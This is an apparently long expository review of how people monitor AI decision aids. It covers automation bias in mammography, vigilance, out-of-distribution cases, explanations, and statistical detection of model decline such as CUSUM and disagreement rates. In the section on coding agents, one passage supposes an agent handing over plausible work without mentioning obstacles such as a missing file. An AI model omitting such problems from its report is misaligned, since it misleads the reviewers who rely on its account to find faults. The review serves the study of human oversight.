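Laplace's rule, a simple rule from probability theory, shows how a reviewer's expectations might change. It estimates the chance that the next output is wrong as the number of wrong outputs so far plus one, divided by the total number of outputs so far plus two. After ten sound outputs, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. After 1,000, it is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. For a reviewer who learns from experience in this way, the estimate falls with each sound output, so it is lowest just before the first failure.

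This reasoning is sound as long as conditions stay the same. If the hospital replaced its scanners yesterday, though, the 1,000 outputs are evidence about how the model performed with the old ones. The reviewer should be much less confident, but only if someone has told her about the change. If she misses the first error, she will count it as another correct output and become slightly more confident.

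In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would detect a single failure. Participants with several tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. The experiment covered only half an hour of sound operation, so it can't show how much worse the problem becomes over months of clinical use. Earlier exposure to failures seems to help. In vigilance experiments, people who first practised with frequent signals did better later even when signals were rare, which is one argument for training reviewers on a model's known failures.

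### The task left to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator therefore spends most of the time monitoring, which people do badly, and has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

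Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work. In a passage reproduced in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it, though someone must then notice when the alarm fails.

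"Cannot" is too strong. The decline Mackworth measured was modest, and in some later experiments with complex displays, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they still missed signals. Her point about responsibility is more convincing. An organisation that relies on a reviewer to catch rare failures has given the reviewer a job that is hard to do well even with great effort.

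Bainbridge also worried that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on physicians, Sánchez (2026) discusses a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so other changes could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it would weaken the judgement a reviewer needs to catch the model's errors.

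### From automation to AI advice

The gauge software acted without suggesting an answer to the participant. But many AI models give the reviewer an answer before she has reached her own, which makes automation bias possible.

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings and deciding what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

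| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experience figure comes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, which also gives the group sizes.

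The design resembles a small departure from validated conditions, since the supposed system went from 100% correct to 70% correct without warning. If the percentages in the table apply to the 40 later cases, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly, below the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. They rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones, so they were still using their own judgment but could not tell which suggestions to reject.

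The size of the effect is less certain. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Some of the gap would also come from differences in difficulty, unless the cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard.

An experiment published in July 2026 addressed two of these problems by using a commercial AI tool and having the same people read the same cases with and without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with prompts from the tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. Readers' median sensitivity on those cancers (the share they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

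Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. In cases with unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were slightly shorter with the tool. These differences are small compared with the drop of 32 percentage points in cancers caught. Perhaps the readers looked in the right places but treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that nothing was there. We can't tell from averages over a whole case, because a reader might have moved her eyes just as often but skipped the tumour.

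When the tool wrongly flagged something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. They were willing to reject a prompt they could inspect, but had nothing to inspect when the tool failed to give one. Many departures from validated conditions would cause missed prompts like these.

Other recent experiments found the same problem with text. In one that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six written cases with a language model's advice. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases for some of the physicians, who then reasoned less accurately. The experiment had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or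 a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

AI advice can still improve results overall. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But the tool was usually helpful in the trial's conditions, so this result gives little evidence of how well readers would have coped if it had started missing cancers.

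### Complacency or sensible sampling

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to look less often at a machine that rarely fails. She will then miss some failures even if she divides it perfectly. To call her complacent, researchers have to show that she checked less often than she should have.

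The rarer faults are, the less often it makes sense to check for them. Suppose a model develops a fault once every 200 days on average, an unnoticed fault wastes four hours of work a day, and a check takes one hour and always finds the fault. Checking every T days takes 1/T hours a day. A fault lasts T/2 days on average before a check finds it, which wastes (1/200) × 4 × T/2, or T/100, hours a day. The total time lost, 1/T + T/100, is lowest when T is 10. If faults came only once every 800 days, the best interval would be 20 days. A reviewer who checked every 20 days would sometimes miss a fault for nearly three weeks without having been careless.

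A stricter criterion can be sensible too. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, a reviewer should flag an output only when the evidence is more than 99 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, she should flag the output whenever the evidence is more likely if it is wrong than if it is right.

The flight simulation offers evidence for both sides. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel, and the computer reset any missed gauge after ten seconds, so participants had little reason to watch the gauges closely. But people dividing their attention sensibly would presumably have watched less reliable software more closely, and participants whose software had constant reliability did not. They also gained nothing on the other tasks, since they steered and managed fuel no better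 than the group that caught more faults. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this type. It finds that the best strategy is the same at any level of reliability, and that people with constant, highly reliable automation used a worse one.

To distinguish complacency from sensible sampling, experimenters would have to set the penalties for checks, misses and false alarms, work out the best checking schedule, and record how often participants checked. They could then tell some participants that conditions had changed, for instance that the hospital had a new scanner. Sensible samplers would immediately start checking more often, while complacent ones would carry on as before.

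Infrequent checking can't explain every miss. The mammography readers had each image in front of them and examined it almost as much as before, yet they caught far fewer of the unmarked cancers. Even where infrequent checking does explain the misses, it may make sense only for the reviewer, because checking takes up her working time while a missed cancer mainly harms the patient. A hospital that wants more checks would then have to give her time for them. Mackworth's results suggest that telling her to pay more attention would achieve little.

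## Experiments on single cases the model cannot handle

Even a fully attentive reviewer could accept a bad output. To study this, researchers show people one case at a time with the model's answer, including cases that the model gets wrong or wasn't built for. Results are mixed on whether people trust a model less when a case is unfamiliar. People do better when they can work out the right answer themselves or when software flags a case as unusual.

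### People and models on unfamiliar cases

Before 2021, most experiments on people working with AI tested the model on cases much like its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this favored the model, and that people might contribute more on cases unlike the training data. They tested this idea on three datasets. Two contained records of American defendants, and the task was to predict whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. The third contained short online biographies, and the task was to identify each person's profession from five options.

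For each dataset they trained a simple model and left one kind of case out of the training data. The pretrial model's training data contained nobody under 25, the reoffending model's contained nobody under 26, and the profession model's contained no biography shorter than 281 characters. They then recruited 1,296 crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs for pay) for each task. Each person judged ten familiar cases and ten from the group that the training data lacked. One group in six worked without any help from the model, which gives a comparison between people alone and the model alone:

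| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On unfamiliar cases, the model's lead over people shrank in all three tasks and disappeared in one, mainly because the model became less accurate. When predicting what defendants would do, people's accuracy fell by about five points, to not much above the 50% expected from random guessing, while the model's fell by 9 to 13 points. People improved by 4.9 points on the short biographies, but the model's drop of 7.5 points accounts for about 60% of the change in the lead. People who worked with the model's help never significantly outperformed the model alone, on familiar or unfamiliar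 cases.

Liu and colleagues think people's behaviour also changed. In the pretrial task, participants agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions when the defendant was young. The same was true in some versions of the reoffending task, but not in the task about professions. This could mean people were catching the model's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants.

I doubt that the drop in agreement mostly reflects participants' judgment of the model's predictions. In the pretrial task, it also appeared among participants who never saw the predictions. For them, "agreement" only means that they and the model happened to give the same answer. Three versions of each task displayed the predictions. In only one of the three, for both the pretrial and the reoffending task, participants agreed significantly more often with correct predictions about young defendants than with wrong ones.

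Participants were much better at judging predictions about professions. They agreed with correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, and the difference reached 30 to 40 points on short biographies in some versions. A biography usually contains evidence of what the person does for a living, but seven facts about a defendant reveal little about what he will do next. Whether people could judge the answer seems to have mattered more for catching wrong outputs than whether the case was familiar to the model.

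The participants were not judges, and the models were simple weighted sums of features. A judge might know more about young defendants, but she would have the same limited evidence in the record.

### When people rely on the model more

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied reliance under covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. It found that people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, even though the model performed worse on them. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, calls this result surprising.

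One possible reason is that a case outside the training data may be hard for the person too. Liu and colleagues suggest this for the short biographies, where participants may have relied on the model because the text was too short for them to decide confidently. Agreement with the model was slightly higher on those biographies than on longer ones, usually by less than two percentage points. In the pretrial and reoffending tasks, agreement was about ten points lower on the unfamiliar cases. An unfamiliar case gives reviewers reason to doubt both the model and themselves, and these experiments suggest that which doubt is stronger depends on the task.

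People may also look for errors in the wrong places. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people predict where an AI system will fail from what humans find difficult. A reviewer who reasons this way would check the cases she finds hard and let easy-looking ones through. That works if the model struggles with the same cases, but language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", an easy task for a person. The approach also would not have helped with the surgical ink that misled the melanoma classifier.

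### Correcting every case by the same amount

Many models produce a number, such as a price or a demand forecast, which the reviewer adjusts instead of accepting or rejecting. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues studied how well people adjust these numbers when some cases are *outliers*, meaning cases that do not represent the training data. They call ordinary cases *inliers*.

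DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues treat the reviewer's job as correcting the model's bias. In simplified notation, let m(x) be the model's prediction for a case x, and let the bias b(x) be the best available prediction minus m(x). The reviewer adds an adjustment a(x), so her final answer is m(x) + a(x), and its distance from the best prediction is |a(x) − b(x)|. The model has to extrapolate on outliers, so b(x) should usually be larger there, and a(x) should be larger too. They predicted that people would instead adjust outliers and ordinary cases by amounts that were too similar, which they call *naive adjusting*.

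Suppose a model's prices are $2 too low on ordinary items and $20 too low on unusual ones, and half the items are unusual. A reviewer who learns only the average error will add $11 to every price. Her prices will then be $9 too low on unusual items, which is an improvement, but $9 too high on ordinary ones, where the model alone was only $2 off.

In the first experiment, which ran online, participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind. People could evidently find a reasonable adjustment for either kind of case on its own, but they had trouble switching between adjustments as the cases changed. A reviewer has to make the same switch when unusual cases arrive among ordinary ones.

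A second experiment tested a warning, shown when a case's values made it an outlier, and an "endorsement", shown when the values were ordinary. The warning reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If the first experiment's figures carried over, people with both messages would still have been about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some cases lay only slightly outside the range of the training data.

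These are large effects for a message that software can generate by comparing each input with the training data. But the comparison covers only the inputs. After a switch to a more sensitive troponin test, for example, the software would classify a positive result as ordinary and issue an endorsement, which could make the reviewer less likely to question the prediction.

Other alerts have had less effect. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) tested alerting radiologists when a model's confidence was unusually high or low. It found no evidence that the alerts changed the combined accuracy of radiologist and model, whether or not the model was right. The radiologists' first answers were often correct, which may have left little room for improvement, and the alerts were brief and easy to overlook. The content of the alert may also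 matter. An outlier warning gives the reviewer information about the case that she can use to choose a bigger adjustment, whereas a low confidence score indicates that the model may be wrong but not in which direction.

### Work that looks finished

People reviewing code have an advantage over people predicting crime, because they can run the code and see whether it works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use that advantage. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. In the last two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

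Participants had to pass the checks before they could hand in their work. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it.

The reviewers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they had left a defect in than when they had fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first three tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the last three), so it was a very poor guide to whether the defect remained.

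Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing in the code:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
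| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most misses came from checks that could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants had to ask how this particular code might go wrong to think of that test.

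Some participants passed that question back to the agent. One described pasting in the instructions and asking the agent to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, the agent may leave the same gap in the tests as in the code.

Programming knowledge helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People also spent longer on the tasks where they dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair itself, so making everyone spend five more minutes might not have the same effect.

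When the checks failed, participants readily recognised that the code was faulty. This is limited evidence of vigilance, because a comment had described the fault and participants could not finish the task without passing the checks. It does show that people respond to a clear signal. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking.

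The effect of seeing a visible failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people had a task in between, so the true difference could be much smaller. Participants also fixed more silent defects after they saw the results of their first three tasks, up from 28% to 51%. Their checks in the second half were more relevant and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often.

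These figures depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The work also had no real consequences, and at least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. The study can't show what share of silent defects a professional team would miss, but it does give good reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence, or the fact that she ran some tests, as proof that she would have found a fault.

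An agent could make the reviewer's job even harder by leaving obstacles out of its report. If it hands over something plausible without mentioning that a file was missing, the reviewer doesn't know where to look and has to discover the gap herself, as with a silent defect.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation showing which part of an image led to a model's answer might help a doctor see that the model relied on the wrong part. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that the survey ran across 13 US states and that each participant read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary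 disease, a long-term lung condition.

For some cases, the clinicians also received an AI model's assessment. About half of them also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the assessment was based on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. In the university's account of the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density.

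The loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the accurate one. If these effects averaged out, a model without heat maps would leave clinicians worse off than no model once it behaved like the biased one in more than about 20% of cases (2.9 ÷ 14.2). The clinicians read written cases in a survey, so they might have been more careful with real patients. Even so, the heat maps helped little, although highlighting the bones was about as direct a cue as this kind of explanation can give.

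To use that cue, a clinician has to know what the heat map means, notice that it covers the wrong area and conclude that the assessment is unreliable. Jabbour and colleagues blame how hard explanations are to understand. I think another problem is that a heat map shows which areas influenced the model's assessment but not how, so a clinician could easily mistake a highlighted area for a sign of disease that she had missed.

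The explanation can also fail to show the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on false cues they had planted in the data, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal a cue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that highlight parts of the input also sometimes pointed to a false cue that the model was not using. A heat map that highlights the ink might help a dermatologist who already knows about the ink problem, but she needs that help less than reviewers who don't know about it.

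Showing people how the whole model works has not reliably helped either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that badly overpriced apartments with unusual layouts. In two experiments, people who could see the model's workings gave final estimates that were too high. People who couldn't see them did better, possibly by luck. They had first guessed what the model would predict, and had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout. That guess may have pulled their own estimates down. A third experiment found practically no difference between the groups in how well they detected the model's large mistakes.

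A reviewer may recognise an unusual input, such as an odd apartment, but wrongly assume that the model has taken its oddness into account.

Liu and colleagues let some participants change a defendant's age or criminal record on the screen and watch how the prediction changed. In the pretrial and reoffending tasks, people with this tool were more likely to say the AI's help was useful. But they were no more accurate, and they agreed with the model's wrong predictions at least as often as people who saw a fixed explanation. In the pretrial task, they were also less likely to name the three strongest predictors as important to their own decisions.

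In a pilot study by the same team, one participant objected that the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release. But Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because the consequences of a violation are worse. Reviewers who reject predictions because the explanation looks odd will therefore reject some good ones, particularly where the model relies on a real pattern that people would not expect.

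People can sometimes tell correct advice from wrong advice without an explanation. Participants in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) followed correct recommendations more often than wrong ones even without explanations. But those who saw which features led to a recommendation followed an average of 62.5% of the wrong ones.

### What a single case can reveal

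A reviewer who knows the limits of the operating envelope can tell from a single case that an input is outside it. For example, a defendant aged 22 is outside the range of a model built and tested on people aged 25 and over. But being 22 is not unusual, so a judge would not suspect a problem unless someone had told her the age limit or the software displayed it. The warnings that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested supply this kind of information.

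A reviewer can also identify a wrong output from a single case if they can work out the right answer or test for it. But a wrong output is only weak evidence that the model has left its validated conditions. Liu and colleagues' pretrial model was wrong on 31.6% of familiar cases and 45.0% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a reviewer cannot see the defendants' ages and thinks the model is equally likely to be receiving either group. After one wrong prediction, the probability that the group is the unfamiliar one rises from 50% to only 59% (45.0 ÷ 76.6). After one right prediction, it falls to 45%.

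A change in what an input means is harder to see. A doctor would have to know about the new troponin test and understand why it affects the model. With a drift like EuroSCORE's, a reviewer would need the outcomes of many patients to find the error, however closely she studied each case.

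## How many cases it takes to see that a model has got worse

A short run of cases is a poor guide to a model's error rate. A model that is wrong 15% of the time will still make no more than one error in about 18% of batches of 20 outputs, and one error is what a reviewer would expect from a model that is wrong 5% of the time. To judge whether a reviewer should have noticed a change, it helps to know how soon an ideal observer, who records every outcome and never tires, could have detected it. Statisticians have calculated this as the *detection delay*, the number of cases between the start of a change and the moment someone flags it.

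### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, for industrial quality control. To apply it to an AI model, an observer chooses a normal error rate, p0, and a higher error rate worth detecting, p1. She then keeps a running score that starts at zero.

1. After a wrong output, she adds ln(p1/p0), where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. After a right output, she adds ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)), which is a negative number.
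3. If the score falls below zero, she resets it to zero.
4. If the score passes a chosen threshold, she raises the alarm.

Each amount reflects how likely that result is at the higher error rate compared with the normal one. With a normal rate of 5% and a higher rate of 15%, a wrong output adds 1.10 and a right one subtracts 0.11, so about ten right outputs cancel one error. Without the reset, a long run of right outputs would offset later errors, as it does for a reviewer who grows more confident with every right output.

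The threshold controls how often false alarms occur. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) state that a threshold of ln(A) guarantees an average of at least A cases between false alarms. For A = 1,000, the threshold is 6.91, and seven errors in quick succession would exceed it.

While the model is wrong 5% of the time, the score tends to drift down and stays near zero. Once the error rate reaches 15%, the score rises by an average of D per case, where

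D = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1−p1) ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)).

The detection delay is roughly ln(A)/D cases. Here ln(A) is 6.91 and D is 0.070, so the score takes about 98 cases to reach the threshold.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, when both error rates are known, no other test with the same interval between false alarms does better in the worst case. So 98 cases is a fair approximation of what a perfect observer would need.

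Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, plot a stream of measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th value. The rise is invisible in the plot, but the test detects it 60 values later. Halving the test's threshold would have caught the rise sooner but caused a false alarm at the 112th value. Xie and colleagues point out that an older method, the Shewhart chart, loses information because it uses only the latest result. A reviewer who judges each output separately and keeps no tally loses information in the same way.

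### Small changes and slow feedback

Small changes take far longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8% instead of 15%, D falls to 0.0081 and the delay grows to about 855 cases. The smaller change can also cause more errors before anyone detects it. A model at 15% makes about 10 more errors over 98 cases than it would have made at 5%, while a model at 8% makes about 26 more over 855 cases.

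These delays are measured in cases whose outcome the observer learns. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day and eventually learns the outcome of one in ten. She would need about 20 working days to detect the rise to 15% and 171 to detect the rise to 8%, plus however long each outcome takes to arrive. A surgeon who noticed nothing wrong after a few months had probably learned too few outcomes to detect a change.

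The arithmetic rests on several assumptions:

- **The observer knows the normal error rate.** A hospital that tested a model on 200 cases and found 10 errors has an estimate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. A later rate of 8% might not be a change at all.
- **She has chosen the right p1.** If she tunes the test to detect 15% and the error rate rises to only 8%, the score still drifts down on average, and she will detect the change only by luck. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume a single known distribution before the change and another after it.
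- **The cases are independent.** Five scans of the same patient may all go wrong for the same reason, and such clusters cause extra false alarms.
- **The change is sudden and lasting.** A gradual decline starts with a difference too small to detect quickly.

The delays are also averages, and in the first example individual delays would typically differ from 98 cases by about 60. Accepting more false alarms doesn't shorten the delay much, because the delay depends on the logarithm of A. Accepting one every 100 cases instead of every 1,000 would shorten it by only 33 cases.

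### When the reviewer is the source of the data

In most workplaces nobody verifies every output, and the only record of the model's errors is what reviewers flag. If a reviewer catches 40% of errors and never flags a sound output, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% appears as a rise in flagged outputs from 2% to 6%. Flagging sound outputs by mistake makes the change even harder to detect. The table uses A = 1,000.

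| What the observer counts | Rate before | Rate after | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, large rise | 5% | 15% | 98 |
| All errors, small rise | 5% | 8% | 855 |
| Flags from a reviewer who catches 40% of errors, large rise | 2% | 6% | 258 |
| The same, if she also flags 5% of sound outputs | 6.75% | 10.25% | 814 |

If the reviewer wrongly flags one sound output in 20, the delay more than triples, because mistaken flags make up about 70% of her flags before the model gets worse and about 41% after. If someone checked each flag and discarded the mistaken ones, the delay would return to 258 cases.

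Unreported errors have a similar effect. If the reviewer corrects the errors she catches but formally reports only one in ten, the delay rises from 258 to about 2,660 cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that adverse-event reports are probably not enough because people seldom report problems with medical devices. A hospital could avoid much of this delay by logging every correction automatically.

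### What disagreement reveals

Often the reviewer never learns who was right. All she can count is how often she and the model disagree.

Take a yes-or-no task in which the model is right with probability a, the reviewer is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

h(1−a) + (1−h)a.

The first term is the share of cases where the reviewer is right and the model is wrong, and the second is the reverse. If the model's accuracy falls by some amount, disagreement rises by 2h−1 times that amount, where h is the reviewer's accuracy. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, disagreement rises by only half as much as the model's accuracy falls.

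Suppose the model's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. An observer who learned every outcome would need about 22 cases to detect this. (The approximation is rough for delays this short.) Reviewers who see only disagreements need longer:

| Reviewer's accuracy | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 42% | 45 |
| 75% | 30% | 45% | 139 |
| 60% | 42% | 48% | 945 |
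| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

A reviewer whose judgments are no better than chance will disagree with the model half the time, however accurate the model is. So disagreement is least useful for monitoring a model on the tasks where reviewers most need its help.

Even a clear rise in disagreement could mean that either the model or the reviewer has got worse. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time would also see disagreement go from 30% to 45% if the model stayed the same and her own accuracy fell to about 56%, perhaps because the cases had become harder for people. She would need some verified outcomes to tell which had happened. She would have good reason to doubt herself, because three-quarters of the disagreements before the change were her own mistakes.

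### When the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the reviewer and the model err independently. A blurred image may mislead both, and a reviewer who sees the model's answer first may adopt it.

Let r be the reviewer's accuracy when the model is right and w her accuracy when it is wrong. The disagreement rate is then a(1−r) + (1−a)w. Suppose r is 80% and w is 40%. When the model is right 90% of the time, this reviewer is right on 76% of cases, slightly more than the 75% reviewer in the table. But when the model's accuracy falls to 60%, the disagreement rate rises only from 22% to 28%, and she needs about 700 cases to detect the change instead of 139.

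If r and w add up to 100%, reviewers disagree with right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their disagreement rate can't show that the model has got worse. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were very close to this point, giving the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. In a yes-or-no task, they would have disagreed with about 20% of suggestions however bad the suggestions were. The actual scale had several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating, which would have made disagreement somewhat more informative. Disagreement can also be more informative if the reviewer happens to be strongest on the cases where the model is weak.

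The correlation may change over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) used cumulative sums to track how often eight readers at two British hospital trusts accepted the findings of commercial X-ray software. Each reader judged 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other, from about 70% to about 83% in the fitted statistical model, although no individual reader's cumulative sum crossed the limits for a confirmed change.

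Luis and colleagues had no verified diagnoses, so they could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust good software or had stopped checking it. Either way, growing acceptance would offset some of the extra disagreement that a failing model should cause, so a hospital that watched only the agreement rate might not notice the failure.

### Pooling reports

Reviewers can detect a decline sooner if they combine their counts, because detection depends on the number of cases checked. Suppose 20 reviewers each check 10 outputs a day, catch 40% of errors and never flag a correct output. A reviewer working alone would need 258 cases, or 26 working days, to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 15%. Together, the reviewers check 200 outputs a day and would reach 258 on the second day.

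Pooling cases also makes false alarms more frequent. At 200 cases a day, a false alarm every 1,000 cases means one every five working days, whereas a reviewer working alone would have one every 100 days. To restore the 100-day interval, the group has to raise A to 20,000. That increases the delay to about 370 cases, still less than two days' work.

Pooling cases can delay detection when the change is local. If only one of the 20 reviewers has a new scanner, and the model's error rate rises to 15% for her alone, the group's overall rate goes from 5% to 5.5%. Even with every outcome verified, detecting that rise would take about 27,000 cases, or 135 working days. Her own verified cases would reveal the change in ten working days. Dolin and colleagues similarly warn that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients. The remedy is to keep separate tallies for each site and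 scanner as well as a total. Halme and Koivunen describe a method in which each site keeps its own score and a central office adds them up. It works even if the change reaches sites at different times, as a new scanner model usually would.

Pooling cases also helps people find out why a model is failing. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, and staff report problems by filing tickets. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed to produce any output. Specialists then had to do the outlining from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Each ticket looked like a separate problem. At the algorithm's annual review, the team compared the failures and found that many involved scans from new CT scanners with very large images or very thin slices.

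These failures were obvious to everyone who encountered one, but linking them to the scanners required comparing many cases. Silent failures would presumably be harder to trace, since fewer of them would lead to a ticket.

### Software that monitors the inputs

Software can check for changes without waiting for error reports. Kore and colleagues tested several such monitors on the chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. One compressed each image to 512 numbers, another used the diagnostic model's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. Each monitor compared a recent sample of X-rays with an earlier one and calculated how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

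The combined monitor was delayed in detecting COVID-19, perhaps partly because it sometimes had to wait for enough images. Each comparison drew 500 images from a 30-day window, which the researchers widened when the pandemic reduced the number of patients.

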